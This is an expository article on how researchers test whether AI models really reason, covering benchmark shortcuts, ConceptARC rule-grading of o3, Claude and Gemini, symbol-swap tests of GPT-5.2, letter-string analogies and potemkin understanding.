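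In a more extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. Although it couldn't see the X-rays, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with on a held-out part of the benchmark, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The language model is a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions before.

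### Mitchell's six principles

Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to test minds that can't explain themselves. Mitchell drew on their methods in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, which appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2026. The principles are:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things. An expression that looks like a happy smile on a monkey is a sign of terror.
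2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general, for example by replacing the symbols in a puzzle.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score. Asking a model to state the rule it used is a first step.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Young babies don't search for a toy under a cloth, but that may be because they forget it or can't coordinate the search, not because they think it has ceased to exist.
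6. Analyse failures and take negative results seriously. GPT-4, for instance, makes more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, which reflects how it was trained.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and writes that AI researchers largely ignore it. She illustrates it with a long dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, babies chose each character about half the time.

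The first group replied in 2015 that small changes to the scenes might have kept the babies from understanding what the climber wanted. In 2024 a much larger replication by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The 2015 reply shows that the second and fifth principles can conflict. A control experiment that removes a shortcut may also make the task harder in an unrelated way, causing a solver that has the ability to fail. The second group could have countered the objection with a version of the scenes that had neither the bounce nor the other changes. AI researchers need the same precaution when they rewrite a puzzle to remove a shortcut.

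### An available shortcut may go unused

The network that solved RAVEN from the answer choices had never seen a complete puzzle. Its success proves that the choices alone can give away the answer, but a network that also sees the puzzle might work from the puzzle instead. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about tests in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the second sentence alone do much better than chance, partly because words such as "no" and "sleeping" are common in contradictions. Their scores don't show that a model given both sentences ignores the first.

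Their test examines that model directly. When it has judged that one sentence implies or contradicts another, they replace the first sentence with one from a random other pair. The right answer is now almost always "neither", so a model that pays attention to the first sentence should change its answer. They prefer swapping to deleting because a model may react strangely to an input with a piece missing. (The same worry applies to questions without images.)

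Across ten datasets, some with images, models relied on the shortcut only some of the time. GPT-3 relied less on the full input when its prompt contained more worked examples, although its accuracy went up.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses an even more specific test on AI judges that have to locate the error in a record of another AI system's work. The test moves a misleading cue elsewhere in the record and leaves the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, moving the cue must have caused the change.

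With images, too, researchers have to test the model with its full input. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) note in *Mirage Probes* that the model's output alone isn't enough to tell whether it used the picture. A model that gives the same answer with and without the picture may have ignored it, or may have looked and found what the question had led it to expect. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) intervened while models were answering. Accuracy fell when they cut off access to the image, and answers shifted towards the content of the replacement when they replaced the stored image information, so the models were using the image in those tasks.

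A benchmark may contain shortcuts even if models fail it without the images. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code letter in each sentence. For example, A with B meant "implies", and A with F meant "contradicts". Neither letter reveals the answer by itself, so a model can't exploit the code if it sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can get every answer right while ignoring what the sentences say.

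Pictures can contain such shortcuts too. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked models whether a certain object was in a photograph. Without the photograph, accuracy fell to near chance, so the models were evidently using it. The researchers then edited photographs that contained the object, replacing it with something unrelated. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene, such as a baseball field when the question was about a glove, seems to have been enough to produce a "yes".

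For ARC, leaving out the demonstrations would be the equivalent of removing the image. A model that still solved the sliding puzzle would probably have seen it in training, because a solver can't tell from the test grid alone that the red piece should move. (Some other ARC grids, such as a symmetrical pattern with a hole in it, do suggest what to do.) If the model failed, that would be evidence that it hadn't memorised the answer, but not that it hadn't been using the lower-digit rule, which a solver can learn only from the demonstrations. To check for that rule, a tester has to give the same model the complete puzzle with the digits changed.

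## What rules do models state when they match people on abstract puzzles?

Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models from 2025 to state the rules they had found in abstract puzzles, then compared the replies with rules that people had written for the same puzzles. OpenAI's o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did. But among correct grids, o3's rules missed the concept the designers intended far more often than people's rules did. It is less clear whether people's rules would still match the intended concepts more often if wrong grids were included, because nobody recorded the rules behind people's wrong answers.

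### Puzzles grouped by concept

The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a benchmark that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It has the same format as ARC but is organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "clean up". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids apiece, and Beger and colleagues count the 480 grids as separate tasks.

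The grouping is meant to make shortcuts less useful. A solver might get one counting puzzle right by using some other feature of the grid, but that shortcut is unlikely to work on ten puzzles that use counting in different ways. In the "same and different" group, for example, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape in one puzzle, keep only the lines that share an orientation in another, and decide whether the two halves of a grid are identical in a third. Moskvichev and colleagues also made the puzzles easier than Chollet's because they worried that ARC was too hard to reveal gradual progress.

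They recruited people online and showed them the puzzles as coloured grids. Each of the 415 people in the final sample saw about 17 puzzles and had up to three attempts at each. On average, people solved about 91% of the test grids within three attempts. They solved 73% on the first attempt, according to unpublished data from the same experiment that Beger and colleagues obtained. People described their solution in words only after a right answer.

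### Asking for the rule and grading it

Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as tables of digits or as images. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to return an answer grid and state its rule in words. They also varied o3's reasoning effort and whether the models could run Python code. Their main comparison uses medium reasoning effort with Python allowed.

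Members of the team then graded the rules by hand, using reference rules from ConceptARC's designers. Besides intended and unintended rules, they had a third category, incorrect, for rules that didn't fit the demonstrations. Take a puzzle in which the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. This miniature version, with invented grids, has two demonstrations:

```
⬛🟥🟥⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
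🟧🟧⬛⬛  →  🟧🟧⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛🟩🟩     ⬛⬛⬛⬛

🟩🟩⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛🟨🟨  →  ⬛⬛🟨🟨
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟥🟥⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
```

Here is the test grid with its right answer:

```
⬛⬛🟥🟥     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟧🟧⬛  →  ⬛🟧🟧⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟨🟨⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
```

In the table of digits, red is 2, green is 3, yellow is 4 and orange is 7. Four solvers might state these rules:

| Stated rule | Fits both demonstrations | Gives the right test grid | Grade |
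|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects | yes | yes | intended |
| Keep only the colour with the highest number | yes | yes | unintended |
| Remove everything red or green | yes | no, yellow stays | unintended |
| Keep only what is orange | no | yes | incorrect |

Three of the four solvers get the test grid right, and only one of those three has the designers' rule.

Grading real rules takes more judgment. One team member graded each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful ones. To find out how much the grades depended on the grader, four people independently graded 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

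```
kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      ≈ (0.85 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49)
      ≈ 0.70
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.70 is good but leaves room for error. Graders could probably tell whether a person or a model had written many of the rules, because people's descriptions often began with instructions such as "Press the Copy button". If the graders expected models to use shortcuts, that could have influenced how they graded the doubtful cases.

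### What the unintended rules look like

Some of the models' rules rely on the arbitrary numbers that stand for colours. In a puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule was to find each cell with the largest non-zero number and overwrite any unbroken run of the other colour directly above it with that number. The designers had meant solvers to notice which colour was out of place, and in both demonstrations that colour happened to have the higher number. Swapping the two colours would therefore break o3's rule, as it would the lower-digit rule in the sliding puzzle.

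Other rules replace a concept with a measurement that happens to correlate with it. In one puzzle, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. The bottom shape is partly covered, so fewer of its cells show. Claude's rule works on the demonstrations and all three test grids. It would fail if the top shape were thin, because a thin shape also has a low density.

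Models also generated rules that people would be unlikely to write. For a puzzle about extracting an object from a repeating pattern, o3 generated a rule that deletes the background cells from each row, finds the shortest repeating sequence in the remaining cells, and then does the same for the columns. This procedure isolates one copy of the pattern in every demonstration, but it does not refer to an object.

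Models stated unintended rules much more often for some concepts than for others. When models worked from digits, about 30% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations missed the intended concept on average. The share was 52% in the "clean up" group, where the solver has to remove stray cells or other noise from a pattern, and 71% for shapes stacked in depth.

The accuracy scores differ by concept too. People solved 89% of the "clean up" tasks on the first attempt and o3 solved 47%. On counting tasks, o3 led by 80% to 61%. Part of this difference may come from the amount of drawing involved, since answers to counting tasks are often a single row or column, while a cleaned-up grid has to reproduce everything that wasn't noise. o3 and people have similar overall scores partly because such differences cancel out.

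### When the answer is right

On tables of digits, with Python allowed, o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks, compared with people's 73%. Gemini solved 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. The table shows how the graders classified the rules that came with right answers:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
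| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that people focus on the intended concepts considerably more often than models do.

The 7% figure for people depends on how one treats the last column. Almost a fifth of the people who solved a puzzle wrote something too vague to grade, or no rule at all. Leaving out these cases raises the figure to about 9%. If all of them involved an unintended or incorrect rule, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since the graders put only a small share of people's clear descriptions in those categories. But people who can't put their rule into words may be less likely to have the intended one, so the true figure could be somewhat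 above 9%.

The way the rules were collected also favours people. Participants described their rule after learning that their answer was right, while the models had to state a rule and a grid together with no feedback. Moskvichev and colleagues had also excluded 55 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, such as "Nice". This was a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it left only participants who had shown some ability or willingness to explain a solution.

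### Counting the wrong answers too

A solver can state the intended rule and still draw the wrong grid. To find out how often a solver recognised the designers' concept at all, one has to add those cases to the right answers with an intended rule. For o3, 9.4% of the wrong grids came with an intended rule. For people, the corresponding figure is unknown, so the calculation for them can include only right answers:

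```
o3:      75.6% × 72.7%  +  24.4% × 9.4%  ≈  57%

People:  73% × 74.0%  ≈  54%   if no unclassified rule was intended
         73% × 91.1%  ≈  67%   if unclassified rules were like the rest
```

The contrast between 27% and 7% mostly disappears across all 480 tasks, where o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time, within the range for people. The study shows that a right answer is weaker evidence of recognising the intended concept when it comes from o3 than when it comes from a person, but it doesn't show that people recognise the concept much more often overall.

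They may well do so, because the range for people excludes wrong answers from those who had the intended rule. Moskvichev and colleagues found that many mistakes in a sample were careless slips, such as a grid one row too large, or near misses by people who had evidently grasped the concept. Others came from people who gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. People also corrected about two-thirds of their wrong first answers within two more tries, although some may have found a new rule between attempts. Each tenth of the wrong first answers that came from people who already had the intended rule would raise the range by 2.7 percentage points, so if half did, the range would be 68% to 80%.

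In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules behind people's wrong answers on the original ARC puzzles. They started from programs that solve the puzzles correctly. For each wrong grid that a person had drawn, a language model suggested small changes to the program, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it reproduced that grid exactly. After they removed answers that looked like slips, the method explained about half of the rest.

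An unintended rule has to fit every demonstration, and only 1.7% of the explained answers came from a program that did. Another 20.9% came from programs that fitted only some demonstrations. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. People's partial rules fitted the first demonstrations more often than the last ones, and LeGris and colleagues suspect that people check the demonstrations in order and stop too early.

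Two open-weight reasoning models had more wrong answers that fitted every demonstration, with 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for the more accurate Qwen3.5-27B. The models' programs also added arithmetic, such as doubling a number or adding one, in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people. Both results agree with what Beger and colleagues found in stated rules. But people and models both tended towards rules simpler than the right one, and their most frequent mistake was to use the wrong feature of an object. Simple classifiers couldn't reliably tell people's errors from those of the models that were more accurate than people.

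These reconstructions don't fill the gap in the ConceptARC data. LeGris and colleagues removed probable slips, so their results can't show how many people knew the intended rule but made a mistake drawing the answer. To find out, a new study would have to ask people for their rule before telling them whether their answer was right.

### The same calculation for every model

The three models can be compared without missing data, because they stated rules for their wrong grids as well. All figures in this table are shares of the 480 tasks, with medium effort and Python:

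| Solver | Right grid | Intended rule with right grid | Intended rule with wrong grid | Intended rule in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 55.0% | 2.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 44.2% | 13.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| People, images | 73% | 54–67% | unknown | at least 54–67% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 20.4% | 19.5% | 40.0% |
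| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 4.6% | 18.9% | 23.5% |

When the puzzles were presented as digits, o3 outscored Claude by more than 20 points, yet the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Part of the gap arose because o3 more often produced a correct grid from an unintended rule. Another part arose because Claude sometimes failed to carry out a rule it had stated. Some of these failures were only in formatting. When Beger and colleagues accepted grids with brackets, commas or other deviations from the requested format, Claude's score rose from 55.0% to 59.2%, while o3's stayed the same. This evidence suggests that o3's advantage was mainly in producing correct grids, so ranking the models by score would overstate its lead in abstract reasoning.

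When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid (40.0% against 29.2% for o3). *Distinguishing Performance From Competence* therefore found that o3's scores overstated its ability to find the intended concepts when the puzzles were given as digits, and understated it when they were given as images. A model can find the right rule in an image and still place cells wrongly. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models given a 20 × 20 grid as an image often confuse a cell with its neighbours.

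With images, o3 made both kinds of error. It stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid on about 20% of tasks, and drew the right grid without stating the intended rule on about 9%. These cases partly cancel out, so its rates of intended rules (40.0%) and correct grids (29.2%) differ by only about 11 percentage points.

### People saw pictures and models saw digits

Tables of digits lend themselves to rules about numbers, rows and columns. A person solving the puzzles from such a table might well write "keep only the highest number" too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that high scores on digits led others to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, so the rules models state when working from digits are the right ones to examine. That is a fair answer for anyone interpreting the scores, but it doesn't show whether people and models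 state different rules because they reason differently or because the puzzles are presented to them differently.

When o3 solved puzzles from images, 19.3% of its rules were unintended, almost the same as the 20.9% on digits, and another 10.7% were incorrect. This suggests that the digits in the prompt aren't the whole explanation for the unintended rules. However, o3 solved only about 140 tasks from images, and it could use Python to turn the picture back into numbers. It might also misread an image and state a rule that fits the misreading, which a grader could mistake for a shortcut.

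The encoding is a more serious problem for the study's vocabulary comparison. Beger and colleagues counted how many of the rules given with correct answers contained at least one object word, such as "shape", "line" or "rectangle", and how many contained at least one grid word, such as "cell", "row" or "value". People's rules contained object words more often, and grid words less often, than those of any of the three models. The same was true of intended rules alone, so models used object words less often than people even when they had the designers' concept.

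A solver that receives rows of numbers will naturally write about rows and values, whatever it represents internally. The researchers also chose the two word lists after looking through the rules, and they call the analysis preliminary. But models used object words noticeably less often in unintended rules than in intended ones, which is harder to explain by the encoding because the input was a table of digits in both cases. People's unintended rules showed no such drop. This suggests that people who miss the designers' rule usually find another rule about objects, while models more often give a rule that doesn't mention objects.

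### Who decides what counts as intended?

The designers chose the reference rules, so a model may lose credit for a good rule they didn't think of. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from people's.

People generally found the rules the designers intended. Of the rules people gave with correct answers, about 91% of those that graders could classify matched the intended rule, and at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 tasks. The intended rules are therefore more than the designers' personal choices, and they are a reasonable standard for judging claims that a model uses the same abstractions as people.

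It is a less suitable standard for judging whether a model has a good rule. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a proxy for containment. But connection to the edge is close to a mathematical definition of being outside, and a programmer might choose it for that reason. Gemini's rule is still flawed. It would leave the middle cell of a solid 3 × 3 magenta block unchanged, even if the block lay outside every shape, because that cell touches no black cell.

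Asking where a rule fails is a fairer way to judge it. Recolouring the puzzle breaks the rule about the largest colour number, even though colours in ARC are supposed to be interchangeable. The density rule fails when a thin shape is on top. Gemini's rule still works after recolouring if its colour names change too, and fails only in a special case. The study counts all three as unintended but doesn't report how many unintended rules are fragile and how many are merely unusual. Its 20.9% is therefore an upper limit on the share of o3's right answers that came with a rule that fits the examples but breaks easily.

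A few of the puzzles are flawed. Moskvichev and colleagues found some that have more than one reasonable answer or that a solver can pass just by copying the test grid. Beger and colleagues found one with a misplaced cell in a demonstration, but leaving that puzzle out hardly changed the accuracy scores.

### Did the model use the rule it stated?

A model could produce its grid in one way and then describe a different way, so Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid that came with it. Among the tasks they could check, the rule and grid matched more than 92% of the time for every model and encoding, and 98.1% of the time for o3 with the digit encoding.

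When the grid is right, passing this check is limited evidence that the solver used the rule it stated. In the miniature puzzle above, "remove the top and bottom objects" and "keep the highest number" lead to the same grid, so a solver could use one and state the other.

Wrong grids provide better evidence. When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 drew 117 wrong grids, and about 61 came with an unintended rule. Its rule and grid disagreed on fewer than ten tasks in total, so most of those 61 grids are probably what the unintended rule produces. If o3 had used the intended rule but described it badly, the grids should have been right. At least in these cases, the stated rule seems to describe what the model did, but it doesn't show how the model represented the puzzle.

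The match between a model's stated rule and its grid also applies only when both come from the same reply. *PotARCin*, which involved some of the same researchers, asked newer models to write a puzzle's rule as a program and, separately, to do other exercises on the same puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1 tasks, when a model wrote a correct program but got another exercise wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time.

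### A different rule on a different day

Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, with the puzzles given as digits and without Python. The overall percentages hardly changed between runs, but the grades for individual tasks often did. All three runs received the same grade on only 54% to 56% of tasks. Any two of o3's runs received the same grade 68% of the time, compared with about 47% if the grades had been assigned at random in the same proportions. Some of the variation may come from the graders, who didn't always agree with one another.

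It is risky to infer from one reply which rule o3 uses for a puzzle, or to infer from an unintended rule that the model lacks the intended concept. Across all the graded runs on digits, including those with less reasoning or no Python, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks, or 86%. In the main run alone, it did so for about 57%. On many puzzles, then, o3 could find the designers' rule but didn't reliably choose it. Its rules may differ from people's partly because it prefers different ones among the several that fit.

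A person's preferences could also vary from day to day. Each person saw a puzzle only once, so there are no repeated human answers to compare with the models' repeated runs.

### Newer models

All three models date from 2025, and later ones score much higher on ARC. Nobody has yet published the same grading for the later models, so the 27% figure shouldn't be applied to them. In a preliminary test by Beger and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC when other symbols replaced the digits, which suggests that it, like o3, relied on the usual digits.

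As models score higher, the kind of mistake they still make could also change. In the reconstructions by LeGris and colleagues, the more accurate models' wrong answers more often came from rules that fitted some or all of the examples. A strong model is less likely to propose a rule that the examples contradict, so its errors are more likely to come from a rule that fits all the examples but isn't the intended one.

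## Does the solution survive new symbols and new uses of the same rule?

A model's stated rule is one kind of evidence about how it solves a puzzle. Testers can get another by changing the puzzle but keeping the intended rule. They can write the puzzle in different symbols, or ask for another use of the rule, such as spotting an example that breaks it. A model that uses the intended rule should do as well as before, while one whose method depends on what changed should do worse.

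Each change exposes only some methods. Here is the test grid of the sliding puzzle in the usual digits and in punctuation marks:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0        ! ! ! ! ! !
8 8 0 0 0 2        ~ ~ ! ! ! &
8 8 0 0 2 2        ~ ~ ! ! & &
0 0 0 0 0 0        ! ! ! ! ! !
```

The lower-digit rule gives no answer for the grid on the right, because & is neither higher nor lower than ~. The line-by-line rule is as accurate as before, since it depends only on which cells match. To detect that rule, a tester could show the solver a finished pair of grids in which the corner piece has broken apart and ask whether the pair is valid. A solver using the line-by-line rule would wrongly accept the pair, but one using the lower-digit rule would correctly reject it, so ruling out both rules requires both this test and the one with new symbols.

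### Punctuation marks in place of digits

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with new symbols after noticing that models' stated rules often relied on the digits. They replaced every digit with a punctuation mark in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and kept the standard prompt. The model ran at medium reasoning effort and attempted each version twice.

| Tasks | Digits | Punctuation marks | Difference |
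|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% | −14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% | −13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% | −5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% | −10.0 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance, since the set has 400 tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 set has only 120, so chance could account for much of the difference, although scores fell in both runs.

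GPT-5.2 kept about 82% of its ARC-AGI-1 score without the digits, so it can solve most of those tasks without comparing numbers. It may still compare them when they are available. If a model uses the lower-digit rule on the usual version of a puzzle but finds a better rule once the digits are gone, the drop in score understates how often it relied on the digits.

Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the usual encoding, meaning that its training on ARC tasks taught it things that help only when the puzzles use that encoding. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) makes the related argument that leading models' reasoning is still limited by what their training covered.

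Other causes are possible. The software that splits text into tokens may join a punctuation mark to the mark or comma beside it. Two cells of the same colour could then reach the model as different tokens, and it would be harder for the model to work out which cells line up vertically. Beger and colleagues don't report checking for this. Models have also seen far more tables of digits than of punctuation, even outside ARC.

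The digit 0 may also help a solver that has the intended rule, because it stands for black, which is usually the background, and readers naturally take a zero to mean "nothing here". Replacing the 0 with an exclamation mark removes that hint. People get a similar hint from the black cells in the picture.

Layout alone can make a large difference to a model's performance. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas writes that older models such as GPT-4 could perform up to twice as well when they were allowed to attempt tasks both row by row and column by column. The rule is the same in either layout, but a vertical line is much easier to find when its cells are next to each other in the text.

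Testers could separate some of these explanations by renumbering the colours throughout a puzzle, so that red is 7, for example. This would keep the familiar digits and change only ARC's usual numbering. It should lower the score of a model that had overfitted to the numbering, but not of one that only struggles with punctuation. Testers could also ask the model to copy a grid of punctuation marks, to check whether it can read the new format at all.

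The result may also depend on how long the model reasons, because a model that reasons for longer could translate the punctuation back into digits before starting the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports scores of 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using GPT-5.2 at its highest setting and its own software.

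### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers had already disagreed about what such a drop means when they tested older models on letter-string analogies. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple way to study how people make analogies. For example, if `abcd` changes to `abce`, what should `ijkl` change to? Most people answer `ijkm`, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it appeared to have an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

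Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), asked whether GPT-3 was instead reciting its training data, in which the alphabet is everywhere. They gave it puzzles with a rearranged alphabet or larger steps between letters, and it did much worse than people on nearly every type. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed with a more systematic study of 263 people and three GPT models. Each puzzle came with the alphabet to use. In this example, e and m have changed places:

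```
Alphabet:  a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z

a b c d  →  a b c m
i j k l  →  ?
```

The right answer is `ijke`, but a solver that uses the normal alphabet would answer `ijkm`. In other puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell replaced the letters with an invented alphabet of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when the alphabet changed, and worst with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of these puzzles right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

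People were less robust on harder puzzles. Some of these added a twist, such as doubling every letter or going from letters to numbers. People solved only 36% of the puzzles with one twist, against 33% for GPT-3, and they too did much worse when such puzzles used symbols.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a rearranged alphabet also tests counting, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, which language models do badly. To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Without code it did significantly worse. 46% of GPT-4's errors followed some other valid rule, similar to the 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's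 data.

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. A person can see which letter comes next in a list without knowing that the current one is sixth. They had also tested models on this, and GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter in a rearranged alphabet and gave the correct preceding letter at least 97% of the time. They add that code helped less with puzzles about sorting letters or repairing a sequence, where turning letters into numbers is less useful.

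The check is good evidence against the counting explanation for puzzles that move one step along the alphabet, although even these require several look-ups and the check required only one. The evidence is weaker for the puzzles in which Webb and colleagues used steps of two. GPT-4's success with code shows that it could find the relation once it had converted the letters to numbers. A rule such as "add one to the last position" works in any alphabet, but GPT-4 found it by turning an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one, which people apparently didn't need to do.

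Much of the disagreement is about what should count as analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues think it is enough for GPT-4 to find the relation when a separate weakness doesn't interfere. Lewis and Mitchell want to know whether it can find the relation as flexibly as people do, given only the puzzle. They had the models answer immediately and left reasoning models for later work.

### A model can pass one change and fail another

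Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had invented as a text version of Raven's matrices. The solver sees three rows of digits with one entry missing, always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell either replaced the digits with other symbols or moved the missing entry to a random position:

| Solver | Original | Other symbols | Missing entry moved |
|---|---|---|---|
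| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 appeared as robust as people when only the symbols changed, though the comparison is rough because the symbol version leaves out puzzles in which the digits go up or down. But its score fell 33 points when the missing entry was moved, even though it located the gap correctly in all nine positions in a separate check. One likely reason is that when the last entry is missing, a language model only has to continue the text, which is what it was trained to do.

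GPT-5.2 had trouble with punctuation, but the small effect of the symbols here shows that swapping digits for symbols doesn't always harm a language model's performance. These matrices have only nine entries, though, and an ARC grid can have 900 cells, so any difficulty in reading the symbols would matter far more in ARC.

People need to take the changed test as well, because they can use shortcuts too. In a set of story analogies, solvers had to say which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. The correct story often resembled the third story sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell rewrote it to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. On the original stories, the order of the options affected only GPT-4, which got all 18 puzzles right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. People scored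 78% either way.

### Potemkin understanding

Someone who understands a rule can usually do several things with it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The paper names this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

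Their explanation starts from why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people fall into only a few of them. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions is enough to find out. Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally:

```
f(x) = 1 if a solver counts x as a valid case of the concept, otherwise 0
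f*   = the correct interpretation
H    = the set of interpretations that people can have
M    = the set of interpretations that models can have

S is a keystone set if, for every f in H:
    f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S   implies   f = f*
```

A keystone set S also has to be as small as possible. A person who answers every question in it correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce all those answers. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all those questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept.

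Suppose that every person who tries the sliding puzzle uses either the intended rule or the line-by-line rule. Anyone who solves the grid with the corner piece must then be using the intended rule. A model that uses the lower-digit rule also solves it, but would fail if the colours were numbered differently. That grid alone is therefore enough to test people but not the model, which can make a mistake that no person makes.

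Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a test designed for people is valid for models if models and people can have the same misunderstandings. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that every misunderstanding a model can have is one that people can have too, even if people can also have others.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition treats every wrong answer as part of the solver's interpretation. A person who knows exactly what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables in a line. The definition would give that person a slightly wrong interpretation, though it is more natural to say that they understand the concept and made a slip. To apply the definition to real answers, a researcher needs to know how often a solver with the right interpretation would slip.

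Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concept correctly 94% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they misjudged about 28% of examples in a yes-or-no test, and failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When a model had also answered some yes-or-no questions correctly, its later answers were only modestly better.

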